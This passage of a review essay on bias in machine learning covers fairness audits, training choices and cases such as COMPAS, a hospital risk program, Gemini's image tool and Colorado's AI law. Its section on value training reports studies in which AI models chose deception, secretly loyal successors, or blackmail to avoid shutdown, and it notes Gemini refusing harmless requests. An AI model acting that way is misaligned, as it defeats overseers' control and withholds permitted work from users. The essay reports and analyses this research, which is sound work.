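The evidence often gives only a range for the error rate. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) proposes varying the assumed amount of mislabeling to see when a conclusion changes. In the worked example, the conclusion changes at the 40% threshold. A department confident that the records had missed between 45% and 60% of B's successes could therefore impose equal opportunity to improve accuracy without knowing the exact figure. On two criminal justice datasets, Fogliato and colleagues found that even small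 biases in the labels could cast doubt on a conclusion about fairness.

Criminal justice also shows how easily a plausible assumption can be wrong. Programs that predict reoffending learn from arrests, but many offenders are never arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Blum and Stangl point to offenses that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. For assault and robbery, however, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested than Black offenders. A designer who assumed that arrest records generally exaggerate offending by Black people would have corrected those records in the wrong direction. The likelihood of arrest also varied widely by place and type of offense, so evidence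 about one set of records may be of little use in judging another.

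## Experiments on architecture, training method and training data

Two models trained on the same data can make different mistakes, so a program may serve some groups worse than others even when its training data is accurate. Researchers can test the effect of a design choice by changing only that choice and comparing the results for each group. A well-controlled experiment shows whether the choice caused a difference, but judging whether the difference is unjust requires knowing what the program is for and how its mistakes affect people.

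### Simplicity bias on balanced data

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that a program can work worse for one group even when the data don't include too few members of that group or link membership to particular answers. Engineers usually suspect one of these two causes when they see such a gap.

The main tests use CIFAR-100, a collection of small labeled photographs. In one test, a neural network has to sort pictures into two classes, the first containing flowers and medium-sized mammals, the second aquatic mammals and carnivores. The network easily tells flowers from aquatic mammals but often confuses medium-sized mammals with carnivores. The first pair stands in for an easy group of people and the second for a hard one. The two groups are the same size, and knowing a picture's group gives no hint about its class.

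Some gap is to be expected, since one group is harder. Bell and Sagun therefore measured it twice, once with a separate network for each group and once with a single network trained on both. The amplification factor is

k = (gap with one shared network) / (gap with separate networks)

k was about 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much older and simpler one. If separate networks scored 90% and 80%, these factors would turn the 10-point gap into about 12 points with a shared ResNet-18 and about 8 with a shared LeNet. But LeNet isn't necessarily the fairer choice. The simpler networks had poor accuracy overall, and Bell and Sagun suggest that they may be too simple to learn either group well.

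They attribute this to networks learning simple patterns first and so giving priority to the group whose patterns are simpler. A preference for short rules put the applicants with foreign transcripts at a disadvantage because there were only 30 such applicants, but here the group with the harder patterns was at a disadvantage even though it was as large as the other.

Several routine settings changed the factor. It peaked at around 1.2 early in training and later settled just above 1, so stopping training early, a common practice, may leave the hard group further behind. Making ResNet-18 wider lowered the factor nearly to 1. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had almost no effect, although Bell and Sagun had expected it to increase the gap. Penalizing how sharply the network's output changes with its input lowered the factor below 1.

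Bell and Sagun then used FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces that annotators have labeled by perceived race and age. They gave each racial group the same number of images and the same distribution of ages, and trained ResNet-18 to assign each face to one of nine age bands. It did worst on faces labeled Black, and the gap was larger than separate training would predict in all but one comparison with another group. For faces labeled white, the gaps were smaller than predicted. In a test on photographs of household objects from around the world, performance on images from the poorest quarter of households was worse than separate training would predict. That result is less secure, because the mix of objects differed between income groups.

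Inspecting the data beforehand would not have revealed which groups a network would classify less accurately. In the CIFAR-100 images, the distance between two classes explained only about 6% of the variation in how well ResNet-18 distinguished them. Engineers have to train the model and check. If they find a gap, deliberately unbalancing the data may reduce it. When Bell and Sagun added more faces labeled Black, until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others, the gaps shrank. Training on the group's existing faces twice as often also helped, but less.

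### Searching for a fairer architecture

If the architecture affects the gap, designers could look for one that makes it small. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* for face identification, in which a system searches a large gallery for a person's photograph. They trained 29 architectures with various loss functions and optimizers, in 355 training runs, on versions of two standard face datasets that had equal numbers of men and women.

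Their main measure of unfairness is rank disparity. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the system placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. A count of zero means the system identified the person correctly. Rank disparity is the absolute difference between the average counts for men and women.

Accuracy predicted fairness poorly. Among the reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.11 on the CelebA dataset and 0.29 on VGGFace2. An engineer who picked the most accurate design could therefore end up with a large disparity, although on VGGFace2 the most accurate models also had low disparity.

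Dooley and colleagues next ran an automated search for designs with both low error and low disparity. They started from the Dual Path Network architecture and allowed nine options for each of three operations in its repeating block, which gives 9³ = 729 designs. The search also varied the loss function, the optimizer and the learning rate. The resulting designs did well on six other face datasets and were fairer than existing designs by race and age, even though the search had targeted only gender disparity.

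Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures and that their designs beat the alternatives on both accuracy and fairness, but their results support weaker claims. On VGGFace2, the best new design had an error rate of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for an ordinary Dual Path Network. The new design was a little fairer but a little less accurate, so choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The search also changed the architecture and the training settings together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement.

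The results of combining the new designs with an older method are stranger. The method randomly changes some training labels for the group on which the model is more accurate, so it deliberately makes the data worse. These are the results for three related designs on CelebA:

| Design | Error before | Error after | Disparity before | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3.25% | 5.20% | 2.18 | 0.03 |
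| 010 | 4.14% | 12.27% | 2.27 | 5.46 |
| 680 | 3.22% | 12.42% | 1.96 | 4.50 |

Dooley and colleagues highlight the first row, in which the disparity almost disappears. But the same method more than doubled the disparity in the two sister designs, so a fairness method that works on one architecture may increase disparity in a similar one. Even in the first row, the overall error rate rose by more than half as the gap between men and women narrowed. Some people would object to equality achieved this way, and rank disparity can't resolve their objection because it measures only the difference between the groups.

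A lower disparity doesn't show that anyone should use the system. Dooley and colleagues make this point, noting that governments use face recognition for surveillance. A person whom the police are tracking for no good reason gains nothing from a system that tracks men and women equally well.

### Compressing a finished model

Engineers often shrink a network so that it can run on a phone. They can prune it, by setting most of its weights to zero, or quantize it, by storing each weight with fewer digits. Either method may hardly change the overall accuracy. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) checked how compression affected particular groups.

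They trained ResNet-18 to decide whether a celebrity in a CelebA photograph had blond hair. They repeated the training 30 times for each level of compression, so that they could separate its effects from chance differences between runs. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The error rates for men and women, calculated from the relative changes that Hooker and colleagues report, moved as follows:

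| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labeled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond but missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 19.09% | 26.78% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the rate rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women, and doubled for older men. They link this to the training data, in which blond women make up 14% of the images and blond men less than 1%. In their view, pruning preserves overall accuracy by losing accuracy on rare cases.

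The other rows of the table complicate this. The share of blond people the network missed rose by 40% for women and 8% for men. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes, or 1.8 percentage points for women and 0.6 for men. The experiment leaves little doubt that pruning changed the error rates unevenly, but which sex it harmed more depends on the type of error and on whether one compares ratios or differences. Mistakes about hair color matter little, but if a hiring or medical program had the same error rates, people would disagree about them, and someone would have to decide which errors matter most.

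Pruning 95% of the weights changed the networks' usual answer for 5,057 images, while quantizing to 8 bits changed it for only about 400. The networks got only about half of these images right, no better than guessing, and rare kinds of face were more common among them. Hooker and colleagues suggest giving these images to a human auditor, who could look for unfair patterns even if the data didn't record people's age or sex. A follow-up, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), examines networks with 80% to 99.5% of their weights removed and proposes criteria for finding the images most at risk and reducing the bias.

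### Filters that choose the text

The proposal to train chatbots on text from educated writers and edited publications resembles something developers had already done. When OpenAI built the language model GPT-3 in 2020, it used an automatic filter to keep the web pages that most resembled sources it considered good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and tested whose writing it selected.

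The filter is a logistic regression, like GRADE. Gururangan and colleagues trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web, and it was right about 92% of the time. A text's "quality" is the filter's estimate of the probability that the text belongs to the first group.

They applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and used census data to describe the area around each school. In a regression covering 968 of the schools, newspapers scored higher if the school was larger or if its area was more urban, had more college graduates or had more expensive homes. Each effect was small. A one-point rise in the average score was associated with either a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees or a doubling of home values.

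The effects add up, though. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, with 60% of local adults holding degrees and a typical home worth $800,000. Another school of the same size and type is in an entirely rural county, with 20% and $200,000. The regression predicts a difference of

0.069 + 0.4 × 0.059 + 2 × 0.010 ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points in the average score. Individual schools would often depart from this prediction, because the regression explained only 14% of the variation between them.

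This is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments on images, because nobody can randomly assign schools to rich and poor towns. Part of the difference may come from what students write about. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower than those that didn't. But the filter would discard a rural student's article whatever the reason for its low score.

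Favoring richer schools might be acceptable if the filter recognized good writing and those schools produced more of it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. It gave much the same scores to news sources that fact-checkers rated reliable and unreliable. For 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and they depended far more on the essay question than on the mark. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than amateur fan fiction. The filter barely agreed with any of these standards, though Gururangan and colleagues point out that the standards have prejudices of their own.

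That counts against using resemblance to published text as a sign of merit. It doesn't test Fabi and Hagendorff's expectation that such text contains fewer insults and strong biases, because nobody measured insults or biases. Removing offensive text directly also has problems. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dodge and others, which found that filters based on lists of bad words disproportionately exclude writing by and about minority groups.

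Gururangan and colleagues didn't train a language model on the filtered text, so their results show whose writing the filter would remove, but not how removing it would change a chatbot. Finding that out requires training several models that differ only in their training text.

### What language models learn in pretraining

A language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then post-training, which shapes how it behaves towards users. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model trained on text about misbehaving AIs will misbehave when told it is an AI. The experiment changed only what the pretraining text said about AI.

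One experiment compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

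The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In one example, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. This table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not from the second.

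| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time, so 45% doesn't show that the ordinary model favoured misconduct. The result in the last row is much more impressive, especially since the effect carried over to situations that the documents had not described. The evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm is weaker, because adding more of them didn't change the results on the second set of questions.

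Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues had other language models write the examples, so they didn't have to find good conduct in existing records, as they would have if they had selected data from well-behaved people. The resulting model scored about four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on advanced chips, so they trained each model only once and couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

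*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that such effects can stay hidden at first. At the end of pretraining, a model trained from the start on text meant to instill chosen values scored 52.1% on a test of those values, while an ordinary model scored 49.3%. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. Tice and colleagues instead found a large gap before post-training and a smaller one after it. Their documents described situations much like those in their test, which may be why the effect appeared early.

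It can also be hard to say exactly what an experiment has changed. *Social Priors* (2026) describes training a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on documents that portray the users of AI, in some cases as people who mostly want to manipulate it. One comparison is with training on Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs. But the two sets of documents also differ in genre, in the situations they describe and in which model wrote them, so any difference in the results might come from those differences instead.

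Researchers can also apply the method to contested values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies it to compassion for animals, using documents added late in training, and people disagree widely about how much animals matter. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use such techniques to give a model harmful values, and they leave open which values are right.

### What post-training changes

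Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how each stage affected the opinions that models express.

The researchers trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on either WildChat or Alpaca, two popular sets of sample answers. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. At many points during training, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Its judgments matched those of human checkers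 92% of the time on a sample.

Training on the WildChat dataset raised a Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training on the Alpaca dataset raised that probability by one point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts matched the data, since 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers generally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so a company could change its chatbot's position on immigration without meaning to.

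Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimization with standard data changed much less. They call the drift minimal, which seems too strong because with one method, SIMPO, support for action on climate change rose by 27 points and support for immigration by 18, both more than the 15 points that Alpaca produced. Still, most of the shifts they report were smaller, and their explanation is plausible. The better and worse answers in the usual data express similar values and differ mainly in style, so the model can learn little about values from comparing them.

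To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. They always marked the supporting answer as better, and compared three training methods on a Llama model. Support for immigration rose by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SIMPO, and didn't change with PPO. The data were identical, so the algorithm caused the difference. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behavior, and when the researchers weakened that penalty, the model's opinions moved more.

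The mathematics of such a penalty shows why earlier training persists. In the ideal case, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the probability of an answer y to a prompt x after training as

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

where π_old is the probability before training, r is the reward for the answer, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the old model in the place of the prior. Suppose two models answer a question with either "freedom" or "love", and one says "freedom" two-thirds of the time while the other says it one-third of the time. If the reward doubles the odds of "freedom" for both, their chances of saying it become 80% and 50%. The same feedback has moved both models and left them almost as far apart as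 before.

Christian and colleagues found that the reward can also carry values from an earlier model. Developers usually get the reward from a reward model, which they build by training an existing language model to score answers according to people's preferences. The scores depend on which language model they started with. When researchers tested one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

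The difference was systematic across ten leading reward models and 27 versions of this question. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships relatively higher. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models before any post-training. They then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preferences, which still didn't close the gap between either version and one based on a third family, Qwen.

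Most of these tests used single words, so they may be weak evidence about longer answers. Still, the difference between favoring "love" and favoring "freedom" is a good example of a difference in values that no one seems to have chosen and that isn't obviously a fault. An engineer who picks Llama because it scores well on benchmarks also gets its slight preference for freedom, probably without knowing about it.

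These findings are compatible with those of Bhatia and colleagues, who compared stages of post-training but didn't vary the pretraining. Evidence from a commercial system supports their findings about those stages. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 report from a team at Google DeepMind, compares the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two kinds of model scored similarly on a range of safety tests, contrary to the team's expectations.

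Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data is often surprisingly ineffective at keeping a model from acquiring that trait. The traits the team investigated included expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

### Training on a written statement of values

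Some developers now write down the values they want a model to have and train it on the document. Anthropic published one such document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It describes the character and conduct the company intends for its model Claude. Outside reviewers commented on it, though whether the wider public should have a say is a separate question.

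Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effects of such training while trying to fix a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios that Anthropic had designed to tempt them. In the best-known scenario, an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues believe the models misbehaved because nearly all the safety examples in post-training were ordinary conversations, so a model acting on its own with software tools fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. In a similar scenario about sabotaging research, Claude behaved much better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had some other name.

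Training a model on synthetic documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail or designed to match the tests, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This agrees with Tice and colleagues' results, which came from a much less capable model.

Further experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 compared ways of teaching the same conduct. The experiments measured the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

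- Imitating about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.
- When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.
- Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice did as well as the best of these, with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million.

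To produce the advice, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The dilemmas alone did little, so most of the benefit came from matching the answers closely to the constitution.

A low rate of misconduct on the test can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios closely resembling the test suppressed misconduct there without making the model better behaved in general. The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment, which is better evidence that it had learned something general. But these are Anthropic's tests of its own models, and most of the scenarios are artificial.

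The tests also concern acts that almost everyone condemns. If a model stops blackmailing people after training on a constitution, that is good evidence that the training works, but little evidence about whether the constitution is right on subjects where people disagree. Kutasov and colleagues' method would apply equally to another constitution. A company could write one that put its reputation ahead of its users' interests, have the model rewrite every answer to match, and still see the blackmail rate fall.

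## Deployed systems and the laws that judge them

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude in fictional scenarios, so its misconduct harmed nobody. Once a program affects real decisions, outsiders can check who fared worse and ask whether a design choice caused it. People still dispute the answer for COMPAS, which estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. In a health-care program, researchers traced unequal treatment to one design choice that had looked harmless, and the manufacturer confirmed their result. Google's Gemini went wrong because of a bias its designers added on purpose.

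### COMPAS

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Defendants answered a questionnaire, and the program gave each of them a risk score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counting as low. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrests. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give the following rates, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk":

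| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the program biased because of the error rates in the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a rating is fair if it means the same thing for everyone. This criterion, equal precision across groups, is also called predictive parity. COMPAS nearly met it, as the last row shows.

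Both sides' figures were correct, and an imperfect program can't meet both standards when the groups' arrest rates differ. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 38%, so the difference in arrest rates accounts for most of the gap.

If Black defendants had instead faced the same error rates as white defendants, 384 fewer of them would have been mistakenly rated higher risk, and 375 more of those who were later rearrested would have been rated low risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, the chance of rearrest would have been 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. White defendants could then have objected that the county was treating them as dangerous on weaker evidence.

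ProPublica replied that Northpointe was considering its customers, mainly judges, and that the program looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies. This is a good reason to care about false positives, but a weaker reason to want equal rates of them, since raising the rate for white defendants to 45% would make the rates equal without helping anyone.

ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record. Differing arrest rates don't explain this gap so easily. But COMPAS also used questionnaire answers that ProPublica's regression left out. Those answers may have been real evidence of risk or may only have reflected poverty, and the regression can't show which.

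ProPublica's data also used the wrong cutoff date for including defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the date, which lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. It matters more for judges who rely on the ratings, because if the error rates stay the same, the share of defendants rated higher-risk who were rearrested falls from 61% to about 52%.

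Whether the unequal errors wronged anyone depends partly on what the county did with the scores. A mistaken rating does serious harm if it keeps someone in jail, but may not if it leads only to an offer of drug treatment. ProPublica's comparison covered scores and arrests, but not judges' decisions. ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests, so their figures could not show whether the arrest records were biased.

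### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complex needs, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients who need it most. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

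The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

The program did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care in that year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how much care Black patients needed.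 Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

In Friedler and colleagues' terms, need was in the construct space and cost was in the observed space. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the program. Northpointe preferred much the same kind of test for COMPAS.

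Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on the same kind of information, again without race, and changed only what each one had to predict. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
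| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The unequal treatment therefore came mainly from the choice of target rather than from the learning algorithm's inductive bias in the strict sense.

Obermeyer and colleagues also report that fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally healthy. None of the retrained models came close to it, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

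Doctors could have corrected the program, because it referred everyone with a score in the top 45% to them for consideration, but they changed little. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised this to 26.9%.

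When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Predicting cost made some sense, since these programs exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. As the table shows, the model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that cared only about cost might have kept the old target. But the stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. This case is much easier to judge than COMPAS because even someone with no interest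 in racial equality would have had a reason to fix a program that overlooked those people.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could create pictures of people, then withdrew it about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) described public outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to produce images of white people.

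In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. He wrote that its users come from all over the world and that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." He wrote that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

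The aim was defensible, as it had been for Google's image search for "CEO". A request for "someone walking a dog" fits pictures of many different people, and always showing the most common kind of person in the training data would also be a bias. But a request for a Viking also leaves ethnicity unstated, and some pictures of Vikings are much more historically accurate than others. A rule that diversifies every picture unless the user mentions race will produce inaccurate ones.

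Google's tuning seems to have made the preference for variety override evidence about the period. The designers could instead have made the preference behave like a prior, which strong evidence can outweigh. Suppose a system starts with equal odds for four ethnic groups, and evidence about the period makes one of them 1,000 times as likely as each of the others. The system will then show that group more than 99% of the time. When there is no such evidence, as when someone asks for a dog walker, it will show all four equally often.

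The refusals are a different kind of fault. Raghavan denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group. But if Gemini refused to depict white people while depicting others, it treated people unequally for no good reason, whatever Google intended. Raghavan gave no figures for how often either fault occurred and didn't describe the tuning in detail, so outsiders can't check how much of his explanation is right.

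The case is good evidence that a bias chosen for ethical reasons can produce falsehoods when designers apply it too broadly. It gives little reason to avoid such biases altogether, because Google could have kept its aim without producing the false pictures. Some critics also objected to the aim itself, and a better design would not have satisfied them.

### Harms that nobody notices

All three cases came to light because people could examine the system's data or outputs. ProPublica obtained its data through a public records request in a state with strong open-records laws. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the program's inputs, predictions and target, and to data on the patients' later health. They describe this access as a rare opportunity because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. Gemini's users could see the pictures it generated.

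Case studies are therefore weak evidence of how common each kind of fault is. One picture of a Black Nazi soldier revealed Gemini's mistake, but no single patient's score could have revealed the bias in the health-care program. Suppose 100 systems have a fault visible in a single output, and another 100 have a fault that appears only in statistics. If people discover half of the first group's faults and a twentieth of the second's, they will know of 50 obvious faults and 5 hidden ones. Someone who read only the case studies would conclude that obvious faults were ten times as common, when the two kinds are equally common.

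If a company adds a bias toward variety and its pictures are fine, newspapers are unlikely to report it, so we can't tell from the Gemini case how often such corrections fail.

Even in criminal justice, where the stakes are obvious, there was for a long time little evidence on whether risk scores were valid or racially biased. ProPublica cites a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 risk assessment methods used in the United States. For most methods, only one or two American studies had examined validity, and the method's developers had often conducted those studies themselves. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of studies on racial bias in the scores.

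The cases also lack a full comparison with decisions made without the software. ProPublica's figures don't show whether Broward County's judges would have made fairer decisions without COMPAS. The doctors' decisions in the hospital study come closer to such a comparison, but the doctors had already seen the program's scores. Laws can improve the evidence by requiring companies to look for unequal effects before anyone complains, as Colorado tried to do.

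### Colorado's definition of discrimination

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from using an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected trait. These traits included race, sex, age, disability and limited proficiency in English. Developers of high-risk systems, and the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The businesses also had to assess each system's impact at least once a year.

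American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means using a rule that doesn't mention the trait but puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. A law limited to disparate treatment would probably not have covered the health-care program, which did not use race and whose makers seem to have intended no harm. Colorado's definition included the word "impact", so it could have covered the program, but only if some other law already made the disparity unlawful. The definition took its standard of justice from existing discrimination law.

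The act covered decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Gemini's pictures were outside its scope, and the list didn't include pretrial detention. The act's list of protected traits didn't include income.

The act made an exception for systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A computer science department could have used a program to find promising students at little-known colleges and invite them to apply. The exception didn't clearly cover a program that favored those students once they had applied, because choosing from a pool is different from expanding it.

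Colorado never put the act into practice. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims, including that the act would force developers to give up the objective pursuit of truth and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The federal government joined the lawsuit on April 24. Three days later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case without deciding whether the act was constitutional. The suspension was to last until the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, which xAI was to request after the state adopted final rules.

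Colorado's legislature then replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and applies only to automated technology used for consequential decisions. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, describes the new approach as notice and disclosure. The privacy group EPIC criticized the legislature for also dropping the required impact assessments, risk management programs and reports to the attorney general. People who receive an adverse decision can still correct inaccurate personal information.

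Algorithmic discrimination is still illegal in Colorado. In *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado Senate Democrats explain that developers and users of automated decision systems may still be liable under existing law, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, with fault divided between them. The main change is who has to look for discrimination. The 2024 act would have required a hospital to check its program for discrimination every year. Now an injured patient, or someone acting for the patient, may have to discover it. A notice that a program had helped make the decision would not have told the patients studied by Obermeyer and colleagues that people of another race were getting help when less sick.

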